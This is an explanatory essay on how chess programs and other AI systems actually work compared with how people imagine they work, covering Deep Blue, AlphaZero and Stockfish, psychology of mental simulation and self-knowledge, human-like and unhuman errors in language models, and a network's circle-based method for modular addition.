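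Between 1968 and 1973, chess programs hardly improved by human standards. David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the program Chess at Northwestern University, had grown deeply dissatisfied with how it picked out plausible moves. After a suggestion by the psychologist Peter Frey, they "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching, ostensibly a more primitive algorithm", as they wrote in a passage quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. Full-width search considers every legal move at each turn down to a chosen depth. Slate and Atkin combined it with pruning, repeated searches of increasing depth, and a table of positions already seen. Full-width programs generally still followed captures beyond the chosen depth, which was Shannon's other improvement and part of type B.

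Their program won the second computer world championship in 1977. At the third, in 1980, Belle, a machine with circuits built specially for chess, tied for first place with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and then won the playoff. *Computer Chess and Search* describes this result as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. One playoff between programs on different machines is weak evidence by itself, but programs of Belle's kind went on to dominate the 1980s.

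Some people who expected machines to win were also wrong, at least about the date. In 1968, the Scottish chess master David Levy bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell, among others, that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by defeating Slate and Atkin's program, though he lost one game to it (Regan, 2017, *Chess and Informatics*).

Regan also quotes a 1990 article by Feng-hsiung Hsu and colleagues, who built chess machines at Carnegie Mellon University and then at IBM. They divided their field into an "emulation" camp, which wanted programs to play like people, and an "engineering" camp, which didn't care whether they did. They placed their own machine in the second camp, writing that it "reaches the same ends by different means" rather than mimicking human thought.

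### Deep Blue

Hsu's machines led to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article in the computer magazine *BYTE*, argues that Deep Blue's creators had always gone to great lengths to exploit speed. In 1985 their first machine, ChipTest, started out examining 50,000 positions a second. Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips spread over 30 computers. It averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match, though its speed is usually given as 200 million.

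Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second. In three minutes, roughly the average time for a tournament move, he would have looked at 360 positions while Deep Blue looked at 36 billion. Deep Blue won the match by only one point, though a person who heard only those figures might expect it to win every game. With 36 billion positions, a full search can reach a depth of about seven ply without pruning and nearly 14 with ideal pruning. Deep Blue averaged about 12 ply and used much of its search to follow selected lines further.

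Even the engineers expected speed to improve play more than it did. In 1990, Hsu and colleagues forecast that a machine examining a billion positions a second would search 14 or 15 ply deep and reach a rating of 3400 on the scale chess organizations use to predict results. Kasparov's rating was about 2800, and a player 600 points stronger should score about 97% against him. Deep Blue, at a fifth of the forecast speed, searched only a few ply less deeply and scored 58% in six games against him. Six games are too few to settle a player's rating, but that score hardly suggests a machine hundreds of points above the champion.

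"Brute force" is also an incomplete description of Deep Blue. Its designers tried to include every rule for judging positions that they could find in chess books, and they added more to deal with known weaknesses of computers. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings. The designers also wanted it to search forcing lines much more deeply than quiet ones. Deep Blue searched the early part of the tree thoroughly and became selective further down, so it combined Shannon's two types of strategy.

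### Hofstadter's prediction

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought that programs might eventually beat everyone, but that they would have general intelligence and do much more than play chess. Such a program might decline a game because it was bored and would rather discuss poetry.

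Hofstadter had reasons to think this. De Groot's work suggested that masters succeed by perceiving a position in meaningful groups of pieces, and Hofstadter believed that this kind of perception was closely connected to the rest of human intelligence. Brute-force programs were improving quickly in 1979 but still lost to masters. He wrongly inferred from how people play good chess that nothing could play it any other way. Deep Blue couldn't discuss poetry or do much else besides play chess.

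In February 1996, an earlier version of Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, though it lost the match. Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realized that it didn't. Kasparov was still a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without deep thought, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

Shannon wrote in 1950 that a successful chess program would force people either to accept that thinking could be mechanized or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". Hofstadter narrowed the meaning, which is reasonable if "thinking" means the flexible, general ability he had in mind, but it makes "requires thought" a poor guide to what machines can do. Before 1996 he would have said that chess required thought, and the game had not changed since.

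### Engines that learned to judge positions

By the late 1990s, computer chess seemed to show that massive search beats human-like judgement. This didn't carry over to Go, where the larger branching factor made deep search impractical and nobody could write a good formula for judging positions. Later results in chess itself also cast doubt on the lesson.

In December 2017, the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from its rules alone. David Silver and colleagues published the full account in *Science* a year later. AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, indicating how promising the move looks, and an estimate of how the game will end.

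To choose a move, AlphaZero follows one line of play at a time from the current position, rather than searching every legal move to a fixed depth. At each step it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good results so far, and that it hasn't yet explored much. When it reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program uses this score to update the average for every move along the line. It repeats this process many times and normally plays the move it has explored most.

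In training, the program played about 44 million games against itself. Adjusting the network's weights brought its initial assessment of each position closer to the result of the search, and its estimate of the outcome closer to the game's actual result. In 1950, Shannon had considered a program that would adjust its own evaluation formula based on its results, but none of the methods he could think of seemed practical at the time.

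AlphaZero then played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, a version of one of the strongest chess programs. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

| Player | Positions a second | Choice of lines | Judgement of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1997 | about 2 | A few promising ones | Experience |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 200 million | All at first, selected ones further down | Rules written by people |
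| Stockfish 8, in the match with AlphaZero | about 60 million | Pruned search, with less attention to unpromising moves | Rules written by people |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | about 60,000 | Those favoured by a network and by the results so far | A network trained on its own games |

AlphaZero searched selectively, as Shannon had recommended. Programmers had abandoned that approach in the 1970s because their hand-written filters discarded too many good moves. AlphaZero's filter came from training, and the search could correct it because it still spent some time on moves that the network initially rated low.

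The program still needed a great deal of computation, but used it to judge each position better rather than to examine more positions. Each position went through a network that needed more than a billion multiplications, on chips designed for that work. DeepMind used about 5,000 such chips to generate the training games. Stockfish ran on ordinary processors, so the two sides' computing power can't be compared exactly.

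Stockfish soon adopted part of the new approach. Version 12, in 2020, added a small neural network for judging positions, of a kind Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, or Japanese chess. A single move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again. This made the network fast enough to use in a search of millions of positions a second. In version 16.1, in 2024, the developers removed the last of the hand-written evaluation. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design, won major engine tournaments in 2019 and 2020, but Stockfish has generally been ahead since.

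The wiki's page on type B strategies describes today's programs as mostly closer to type A, with some selectivity. That may understate how selective they are. On a desktop computer, Stockfish can report a search of 30 ply within a minute. With 30 possible moves at each turn, a full search to that depth would have to examine about 3 × 10²² final positions even with ideal pruning, which would take nine million years at 100 million positions a second. Stockfish's table of positions already seen reduces the work, but most of the difference comes from rules that make the program search unpromising moves less deeply or skip them.

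Some networks play well without explicit search. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million weights on positions from ten million human games. For each legal move, the network estimates the chance of winning, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, a rating very few human players could match.

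Search still played a part in its training, because the network learned to imitate estimates that Stockfish had produced by searching. The network did worse against other engines than against people, and it was weaker than Stockfish. But it showed that a strong chess program doesn't necessarily work through millions of positions during a game, and may have done most of the work months earlier, in training.

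### "The Bitter Lesson"

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a wider conclusion from chess in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of a particular field. Building in such knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but in time it limits the program, and general methods overtake it as computation becomes cheaper. His main examples included Deep Blue, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

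Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation, though people sometimes remember his argument as the claim that brute force wins. AlphaZero used both methods and needed no human games or chess books. Stockfish's developers replaced an evaluation they had refined for more than a decade with a trained one. These cases support his view that hand-written knowledge of a field tends to lose to search and learning in the long run.

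The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in "A Better Lesson". He argued that the successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, which had moved to other parts of them. For instance, people usually design networks that recognize objects in photographs so that they can recognize the same object anywhere in the picture. He also objected that enormous computations are expensive and that computing power might not keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

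Modern chess engines fit the first part of his reply quite well. Programmers wrote Stockfish's rules for neglecting unpromising moves, and they keep a proposed change only if it performs well enough over many thousands of test games on volunteers' computers. Sutton could answer that the testing matters more than where an idea came from, but a program that invented its own search rules would be a much clearer example of his lesson.

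Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher, objected that learning with few built-in assumptions requires a great deal of data, which is scarce in many fields. His objection matters more for predictions outside chess. AlphaZero could play 44 million games because a computer can apply the rules of chess perfectly with very little computation, but a program that designs medical treatments can't try 44 million of them on patients. In fields without an accurate simulator, human knowledge may remain valuable for much longer.

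Sutton's lesson is also too general for anyone to predict from it which method a particular machine will use. In the ideal case, pruning reduced Shannon's six-ply search from 729 million positions to about 54,000, a reduction of more than ten thousand times on the same hardware. Pruning depends on knowledge of two-player games but not of chess, so Sutton could count it as a general method, but nobody would discover it just by expecting more computing power. Someone who had learned from Deep Blue that the machine that examines the most positions wins would also have wrongly expected Stockfish 8 to beat an opponent that examined a thousandth as many.

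## Why do people imagine a machine working as they would?

Hofstadter asked how people play good chess and concluded that a champion program would have to play the same way. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several reasons why someone might reason about a machine by starting from how people do the task. Most of their evidence comes from research on how people understand one another or themselves, so it is only indirect evidence of how they understand machines.

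### Putting oneself in the other's place

A chess player can guess an opponent's next move by imagining sitting on the other side of the board and choosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) uses this example to introduce simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed separately in 1986. On their account, the player imagines having the opponent's goals and beliefs, decides as usual on that basis, and attributes the decision to the opponent. This mental simulation requires no general knowledge of how minds work, because the player's own mind serves as the model.

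Supporters of the rival view, the theory-theory, think that people have a body of mostly unspoken knowledge about minds, including rules such as "people usually do what they believe will get them what they want". Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the two views to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or build a model of the plane and test it. Many researchers now think that people reason about minds in both ways.

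Simulation theorists expect people who imagine being someone else to attribute their own knowledge and preferences to that person, because setting these aside takes effort and by default people don't do it. At Stanford University in 1990, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table and guess how often a listener would recognize the song. They expected listeners to succeed about half the time, but the listeners named 3 songs out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and failed to allow for listeners who heard only knocking. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute, because a theory-theorist could say that the tappers had a poor theory of listeners, but it does show how far people's own experience can mislead them about others.

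Simulating another mind, by imagining being in its place, works best when that mind is like one's own. In 1987 the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that if he imagined being a suspension bridge in a high wind, the result would depend entirely on what he knew about physics. He thought that imagining another person's beliefs also required a theory. Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman replied that a bridge does require a theory but a person doesn't, because one human mind can run much the same process as another. Their defense of simulation doesn't extend to anything that works very differently from a human mind. A chess program has a goal and chooses between moves, so people are inclined to simulate it, but nobody can simulate alpha-beta pruning through a tree of millions of positions. Someone who has never heard of pruning will probably imagine choosing a move as a person would.

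Heal also limits simulation to steps that make sense as reasoning. Simulation is enough to predict that a friend who wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant delivers it will call the restaurant. But predicting what the friend will do after taking a drug requires knowing what the drug does. By the same standard, a person can simulate comparing two files, but needs a hash function's formula to know which code it will give each file.

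Whether people simulate machines is less certain. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo argued in 2007 that people start with what they know about themselves, because it comes to mind most easily, and correct it if they know something about the other agent and care enough to use it. Sören Krach and colleagues (2008) scanned people's brains while they played a simple game against opponents they took to be a laptop, two kinds of robot and a person. Brain regions associated with thinking about other minds were more active the more human the opponent seemed, so people may simulate a plain computer less than they simulate each other. But those regions do other things too, and researchers can't tell from a scan whether anyone pictured the laptop reasoning as they did.

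### The intentional stance

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) defends a way of predicting chess computers that sounds much like simulation. It describes three "stances" that a human opponent could take. From the design stance, the opponent works through the program's instructions and assumes that the machine will carry them out. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the state of the circuits using the laws of nature. Dennett thought this would take enormous effort for a chess computer, though it is the natural way to predict a breakdown, as when someone notices that the machine isn't plugged in. From the intentional stance, which is the method Dennett defended, the opponent asks which move would be most rational, given the aims of chess, the rules, and the information the computer has.

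Dennett argued that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. A human player's best hope of predicting the computer's move was to look for the strongest one and assume that the computer would find it. Dennett thought this prediction would work equally well whether or not the computer really had beliefs and desires. He also imagined explorers on another planet predicting the behaviour of unfamiliar creatures by assuming that natural selection had fitted them to their surroundings. The explorers would have to assume that the creatures perceive things and act sensibly, but not that they share any human hopes or foibles. Dennett called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing".

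Strictly speaking, the intentional stance isn't mental simulation, because the player asks what move would be best, not "what would I do?" But the two are hard to keep apart in practice, because a chess player has only their own judgement for finding the best move. Dennett admitted that the prediction may fail if the computer is better at this than the player. He also called such predictions "very precarious" because the position may have no single best move, the player may be wrong about what information the computer has, and the design may have a weakness. Nobody would foresee the blunders of Shannon's fixed-depth program by asking what a rational player would do, but someone who knew where its search stopped could foresee them.

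Dennett's argument is also only about which move the computer will choose. A player could correctly expect Deep Blue to take back a queen without learning anything about how it searched millions of positions. People go wrong when they infer that because the computer will find the best move, it will find it the way they would, which Dennett's argument doesn't support.

### What people know about their own methods

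The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often don't know how they do a task. If so, they can learn less from imagining themselves doing it. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

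Nisbett and Wilson also described a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution was to attach a weight to a cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and many then solved the problem within a minute. Few mentioned the hint. One, a professor of psychology, said he had pictured monkeys swinging through trees. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked about their own thinking often infer a plausible cause for their answer rather than observing how they reached it. Outsiders who had only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it.

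Other psychologists thought this went too far. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that the effect of position appeared only when the researchers added up many people's choices, so no single shopper could have noticed it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people give much better reports if they say what they are thinking during a task than if someone asks them afterwards why they did it. De Groot had asked his chess masters to think aloud, and learned a good deal about which moves they considered. But the masters couldn't tell him why the good moves came to mind first, which is what a programmer trying to copy them would most have wanted to know.

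The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes this line in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) to explain why researchers kept underestimating their task. Her examples are making sense of a scene, holding a conversation and walking down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. People do these things with so little conscious effort that they notice hardly any steps, and they easily conclude that there aren't many. Hans Moravec made a version of the same point when he observed that such things are harder for machines than chess. Minsky's line is an aphorism, and it doesn't apply to methods that people learned as explicit rules, such as long multiplication, which most adults can describe.

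People also overrate how well they understand the things around them. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of devices such as zips, locks and sewing machines, write out step by step how some of them worked, and then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were clearly lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. If the same happens with computers, people who think they know how a machine does a job will have no reason to look for another method.

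Two of Rozenblit and Keil's findings make this harder to apply to computers. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts, and a computer hides nearly all of its steps. It was also missing for procedures such as baking a cake. A person's way of sorting a pile of papers is a procedure, so people may know quite accurately whether they can describe it. Meyers and colleagues (2023) also found, in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, that trying to explain one thing lowers people's ratings of how well they understand something unrelated. The drop therefore can't come only from discovering particular gaps in one's knowledge, and may partly be a general loss of confidence after a difficult exercise.

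### "Artificial Addition"

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, imagines a world in which people can add but don't know how they do it. Calculators there work from a giant table in which experts have typed every sum for numbers from zero to a hundred, and they report an error if someone asks for 200 plus 200. Philosophers argue about whether the machines are really adding. Researchers variously want to type in more facts, let the machines learn sums from the Web, imitate evolution, scan a brain, or wait for computers as powerful as brains, but nobody tries to learn what addition is.

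Bigger tables won't get them far. A table of every sum for numbers from zero to a hundred has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. A modern processor can add two numbers that are each 32 binary digits long, and a table of all those sums would need 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion. The processor works on the digits instead, so it needs no such table. Each column has two digits and possibly a one carried from the column before, which makes eight cases, and the processor applies the same eight cases to all 32 columns. Someone who thinks of "thirty-seven" as an object with no parts can't discover this method, however much computing power they expect to have.

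Yudkowsky concludes that people who don't understand a problem will propose clever ways around their ignorance, and that these don't work. He expected readers to complain that he was arguing from fiction, so he added a real case. A burglar alarm suggests a burglary, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglary less likely. Researchers had tried to handle such reasoning by adding exceptions to ordinary logic, until Judea Pearl showed how to do it with diagrams of probabilities.

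Two of the proposals Yudkowsky made fun of have done rather well since 2007. One of his characters wants an adding machine that learns by exploring the Web, and another wants to train neural networks to do arithmetic without their creators ever understanding how. Large language models, trained largely on text from the Web, can now add, though nobody wrote a method of addition into them. Their engineers never had to acquire the understanding of addition that he thought they lacked, although he could reply that inventing the training procedure took insight into learning. The engineers may still not know how a particular model adds, since even the explanation it generates of its arithmetic can be wrong.

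Addition also suited his argument because it has a short, exact method. Nobody has found comparable rules for recognizing a cat in a photograph, yet trained networks now do it well. The parable is better evidence for the weaker claim that people who don't know how a task is done are poor judges of the obstacles, whether they say it can't be done or have a plan for doing it.

The people in the parable imagine a calculator that stores answers and plays them back. They can't imagine it adding as they do, because they know nothing about how they add.

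### Is 798 even?

People know the rule for telling even numbers from odd ones, but they don't apply it as a machine would. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (Lupyan, 2013) reports experiments in which educated adults sorted numbers, shapes and people into categories with exact definitions. Some classified 798 as odd, although the participants knew that only the last digit decides whether a number is even, according to *Even or odd* (2013), a news item from Lupyan's university, UW-Madison. Many rejected scalene triangles, whose sides all have different lengths, as triangles. People made these mistakes even when they had unlimited time, and even when they could state the full definition.

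According to Medical Xpress' *Understanding the difference between 'human smart' and 'computer smart'* (2013), Lupyan's explanation is that people can't help processing digits other than the last. The 7 and the 9 in 798 are odd, so the whole number seems nearly odd, and to some people actually odd. A sizeable minority also thought that 400 was more even than 798. A blog post on the research, *the mind is not digital computer* (2013), adds that participants considered older women with more grandchildren more grandmotherly, although one grandchild is enough to make any woman a grandmother, and that Lupyan used control experiments to rule out other explanations. He concluded that when people follow a rule, they "never fully abstract from the specifics of the input". He regards this as a drawback of human flexibility.

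A program that tests a number's last digit ignores the other digits, and it treats the billionth number exactly like the first. This consistency affects which methods seem natural. Sorting a million files takes about 20 million comparisons, and a clerk who got one in a thousand wrong would make 20,000 mistakes. No sensible person working by hand would choose a method that depends on doing a dull step perfectly 20 million times, but a programmer can readily choose it for a computer.

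Lupyan's experiments don't show that people expect machines to share this weakness. Hardly anyone would expect a pocket calculator to call 798 odd. Most participants classified the numbers correctly, and Lupyan says that some people follow rules very well. His results show that people and machines follow rules more differently than we might suppose, but someone who predicts a machine by imagining a tireless, perfectly careful clerk has already allowed for much of that difference.

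### A hidden mind in the program

Beginning programmers have to predict what a machine will do from its exact instructions, so their mistakes are unusually informative. In *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, Roy Pea (1986) identified three kinds of mistake, which he called parallelism, intentionality and egocentrism. They appear in different programming languages and at every age from primary school to university.

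*Why Is programming an unnatural activity?*, a message to a mailing list about educational software, summarizes his work and gives an example of parallelism. The first instruction in a short program tells the computer to print "Hello" if a quantity called Size equals 10. The next makes Size count upwards and prints each value. Eight out of 15 high-school students in their second year of programming expected "Hello" to appear after the 10. But the computer checks Size only once, before the counting starts. The students read the program as if the first instruction stayed active while the second one ran.

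In an intentionality bug, the student assumes that the program has goals and can see what will happen elsewhere in it. In an egocentrism bug, the student assumes that the code expresses more of what they meant than it does. The message's writer admits to finding egocentrism bugs all the time in code by experienced programmers, including their own. Pea traced all three kinds of bug to a "superbug", the assumption that a hidden mind somewhere in the programming language can interpret what the programmer intends.

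People assume that other people will work as they would, usually with good reason. In the 1970s Lance Miller asked college students who knew nothing about computers to write instructions for other people to follow. The students seldom wrote loops, which are explicit commands to repeat a step until some condition holds, although they could understand loops others had written. A person told to put the red files in the tray will keep going until no red files are left, so the writer doesn't need to spell out the repetition.

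The superbug is Pea's interpretation, though, and the students' mistakes can be explained without it. "If the phone rings, answer it" applies all day. A student who reads "if" in a program the same way has misunderstood one word, and needn't believe in a hidden mind. A spreadsheet formula even behaves as those eight students expected, because it updates whenever the number it refers to changes. The example shows that people carry over habits from ordinary language, but it's weaker evidence that they think of the computer as a person.

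### The machine as a rule-follower

Many people who have never programmed picture a computer in nearly the opposite way, as something that takes everything literally and never forgets. In *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria* (2025), Sasha Mitts, a researcher at Meta, studied how people think an AI system reasons about videos. Mitts first interviewed eight people, who watched short clips, answered questions such as which cup an object was under after a shuffle, and explained how they had worked it out. Then they saw an AI system's answers and said how they thought it had reached them. Mitts drew up a list of six skills from these interviews, and 1,515 people rated how important each skill had been for them and for the AI system.

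| Skill | Very or extremely important for themselves | For the AI system | What people assumed about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritizing | 76% | 76% | It has seen enough data to know what matters |
| Memorizing | 75% | 77% | It has perfect memory because it is a machine |
| Interpreting | 67% | 72% | It is literal and takes things at face value |
| Discerning | 63% | 72% | It is formulaic and only as smart as its training data |
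| Contextualizing | 62% | 64% | It easily finds patterns |
| Empathizing | 58% | 65% | It is robotic and has no feelings |

People rated themselves and the AI system very similarly on six skills, as though both had solved the problem in the same way. But the survey may have produced this result, because the six skills came from interviews about how people did the task. A respondent who suspected that the system worked quite differently had no way to say so.

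The assumptions in the last column are less open to this objection, because they came up in the interviews. They describe a conventional program fairly well. The program that looks for duplicate files is literal, and it keeps exact codes for everything it has read. The assumptions are much less accurate for an AI system that answers questions about videos. Such a system often receives only a sample of frames, so its memory of the shuffle can have gaps that a human viewer's wouldn't. It can also interpret a loosely worded question, which a literal machine couldn't.

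The stereotype leads people to expect too much accuracy. Mitts's participants often assumed that the system was right when it was wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they sometimes doubted themselves or thought of a justification for its answer. Dennett wrote in 1971 that when a prediction about another person fails, people first suppose that the person didn't hear or know something, and only later question whether the person is being rational. The participants seem to have given the machine the same benefit of the doubt, partly because they believed that it couldn't be distracted.

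A beginner who thinks a program has a hidden mind is making a different mistake from a survey respondent who thinks an AI system has perfect memory. Reminding the beginner that the computer is only following rules would help, but the same reminder would make the respondent more confident that the system had counted correctly.

### The words people use for machines

The people who build and describe AI systems may be partly to blame. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then assumed that those parts did some understanding. He called such names wishful mnemonics and suggested using "G0034" instead, to see whether anyone would still be convinced that the part understood anything. Mitchell treats this as one of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, and finds it in more recent statements.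 For instance, David Silver, who led the research on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, said of one match that the program "thought it would win" only towards the end. AlphaGo had calculated an estimate of its chance of winning, and the estimate had risen. The researchers know this, but Mitchell worries that the shorthand misleads the public and unconsciously affects experts.

The names of tests can mislead in the same way. By 2021, programs had scored higher than people on several tests with names like "reading comprehension", and newspapers reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell replies that many of these tests allow shortcuts. A program can learn which patterns of words tend to go with the right answer, and so do well without the skill the test is named after. A reader who pictures a person passing the test will also picture the program using a person's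 method.

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is treating every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. She takes this from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mental simulation would help explain this fallacy, since a person who plays superb chess can also do many other things. The other two she describes are the beliefs that what is easy for people will be easy for machines and that intelligence is all in the brain.

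Mitchell supports her case with quotations and history, which can't show that the words cause the mistakes. Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of words more directly. They gave people the same conversational assistant, secretly operated by a human, under descriptions that suggested different levels of competence. People were more eager to try the assistant when its description suggested high competence, but those who used it rated it better when the description had led them to expect less. So a description can change what people expect of a system, although the researchers didn't ask participants how they thought the assistant worked.

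Some of Mitchell's examples are out of date. In 2021 she listed conversation among the hardest things for machines, and a year later chatbots were conversing fluently with millions of people. The chatbots also gave people a better reason to imagine a machine as a person.

### Systems trained on human writing

A language model starts its training by predicting how passages of mostly human writing continue, which often depends on what the writer knew, wanted or had misunderstood. Imagining a person might therefore help people predict a language model's behavior much better than it helped them predict a chess program such as Deep Blue, which nobody trained to resemble a human. Pea's superbug, the novice programmer's belief that the computer can work out what they mean, has already become a fairly good working assumption for anyone using a chatbot, because a chatbot will usually fill in what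 a hasty request leaves out.

In some experiments, language models have behaved much as people do. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave several models logic problems that people often get wrong because they tend to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and to reject a valid one if they don't. The models tended to make the same mistakes. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on more than ten million choices that people had made in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' own models did in nearly every experiment. But it needed the extra training to do this so well, so the result shows what a language model can be trained to do more than how an ordinary chatbot behaves.

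The resemblance can also disappear from one generation of models to the next. Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) gave language models trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. As models grew larger, they gave the tempting answer more often, much as people do, but the first ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. Someone who expected human mistakes based on the earlier models would have been wrong about the later ones.

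Other mistakes look odd from a human point of view. Mitchell cites images altered so slightly that people see no difference, though an image-recognition network now misidentifies what they show. She takes such errors as a sign that these networks don't understand their data, at least in the human sense. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found something comparable in language models. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), they asked GPT-4 to decode sentences in which each letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It also did better with a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts, though a person who had learned to count back 13 letters could count back 12 just as easily. OpenAI's later model o1 was much more accurate, but it still did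 better when the hidden sentence was a likely one.

Like Lupyan's participants, GPT-4 had trouble applying a simple rule without regard to the details of the case. The participants couldn't ignore the 7 and the 9, and GPT-4's answers were affected by how likely the sentence was. People who think of machines as strictly literal wouldn't expect this. But imagining oneself working on the cipher wouldn't reveal which details affected GPT-4, whereas knowing that the model learned by predicting text helps.

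Yudkowsky has argued that predicting human writing is different from being a human writer, and in some ways harder. A scientist writing up an experiment reports what happened, but a model predicting the results section from the text before it must work out what probably happened. A system trained this way could learn methods that none of the writers used, though it does not follow that any given model has done so.

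Developers now also train many language models on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, and reward whatever reasoning leads to a correct answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its R1-Zero model learned to reason well this way without first training on worked examples of human reasoning, but that its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. DeepSeek then trained another version, R1, with examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. R1's reasoning resembles human reasoning partly because DeepSeek deliberately trained it to.

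## What methods do trained neural networks find?

DeepSeek trained R1 to write its reasoning in a readable form, but the words a model writes don't necessarily describe the calculations that produced them. Anyone with the network's weights can follow every one of those calculations, though it is hard to work out what method billions of multiplications and additions carry out together. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability try to do this, and some of their clearest results concern arithmetic, where most people know how they would get the answer themselves.

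### Addition on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Most people would add 7 and 8 to get 15, then subtract 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the same task with 113 numbers on the clock instead of 12, and found that it had learned a different method.

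The network places each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 7 lies at 210 degrees and 8 at 240. Adding these angles gives 450 degrees, which is a full turn plus 90 degrees, the position of 3. A full turn has the same effect as subtracting 12, so the method needs no separate subtraction step.

The network stores each position as two numbers, the cosine and the sine of its angle, which together fix a point on the circle. For 7 they are about −0.87 and −0.5, and for 8 about −0.5 and −0.87. If A and B are the two angles, school trigonometry gives the cosine and sine of their sum:

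cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 belong to an angle of 90 degrees. The network still has to turn this point into an answer, so it gives every candidate c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the numbers to add and w is the angle of one step, here 30 degrees. If c is 3, the angle is 30 × (15 − 3), or 360 degrees, and its cosine is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. The other candidates score less the further they lie from 3 on the clock:

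| Candidate | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2 degrees apart. The right answer would score 1 and the numbers beside it 0.998, which makes them hard to tell apart. The network uses five circles at once, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the 3.2-degree angle, so neighbouring numbers end up far apart. The right answer scores 1 on all five circles. The number after it scores between 0.71 and −0.97, and if all the circles count equally, its total is about −2, compared with 5 for the right answer.

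The network came to use this method only later in training. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this late improvement grokking. Someone who guessed that the network had memorized a table of sums, like the calculators in Yudkowsky's parable, would have been right about the early stage.

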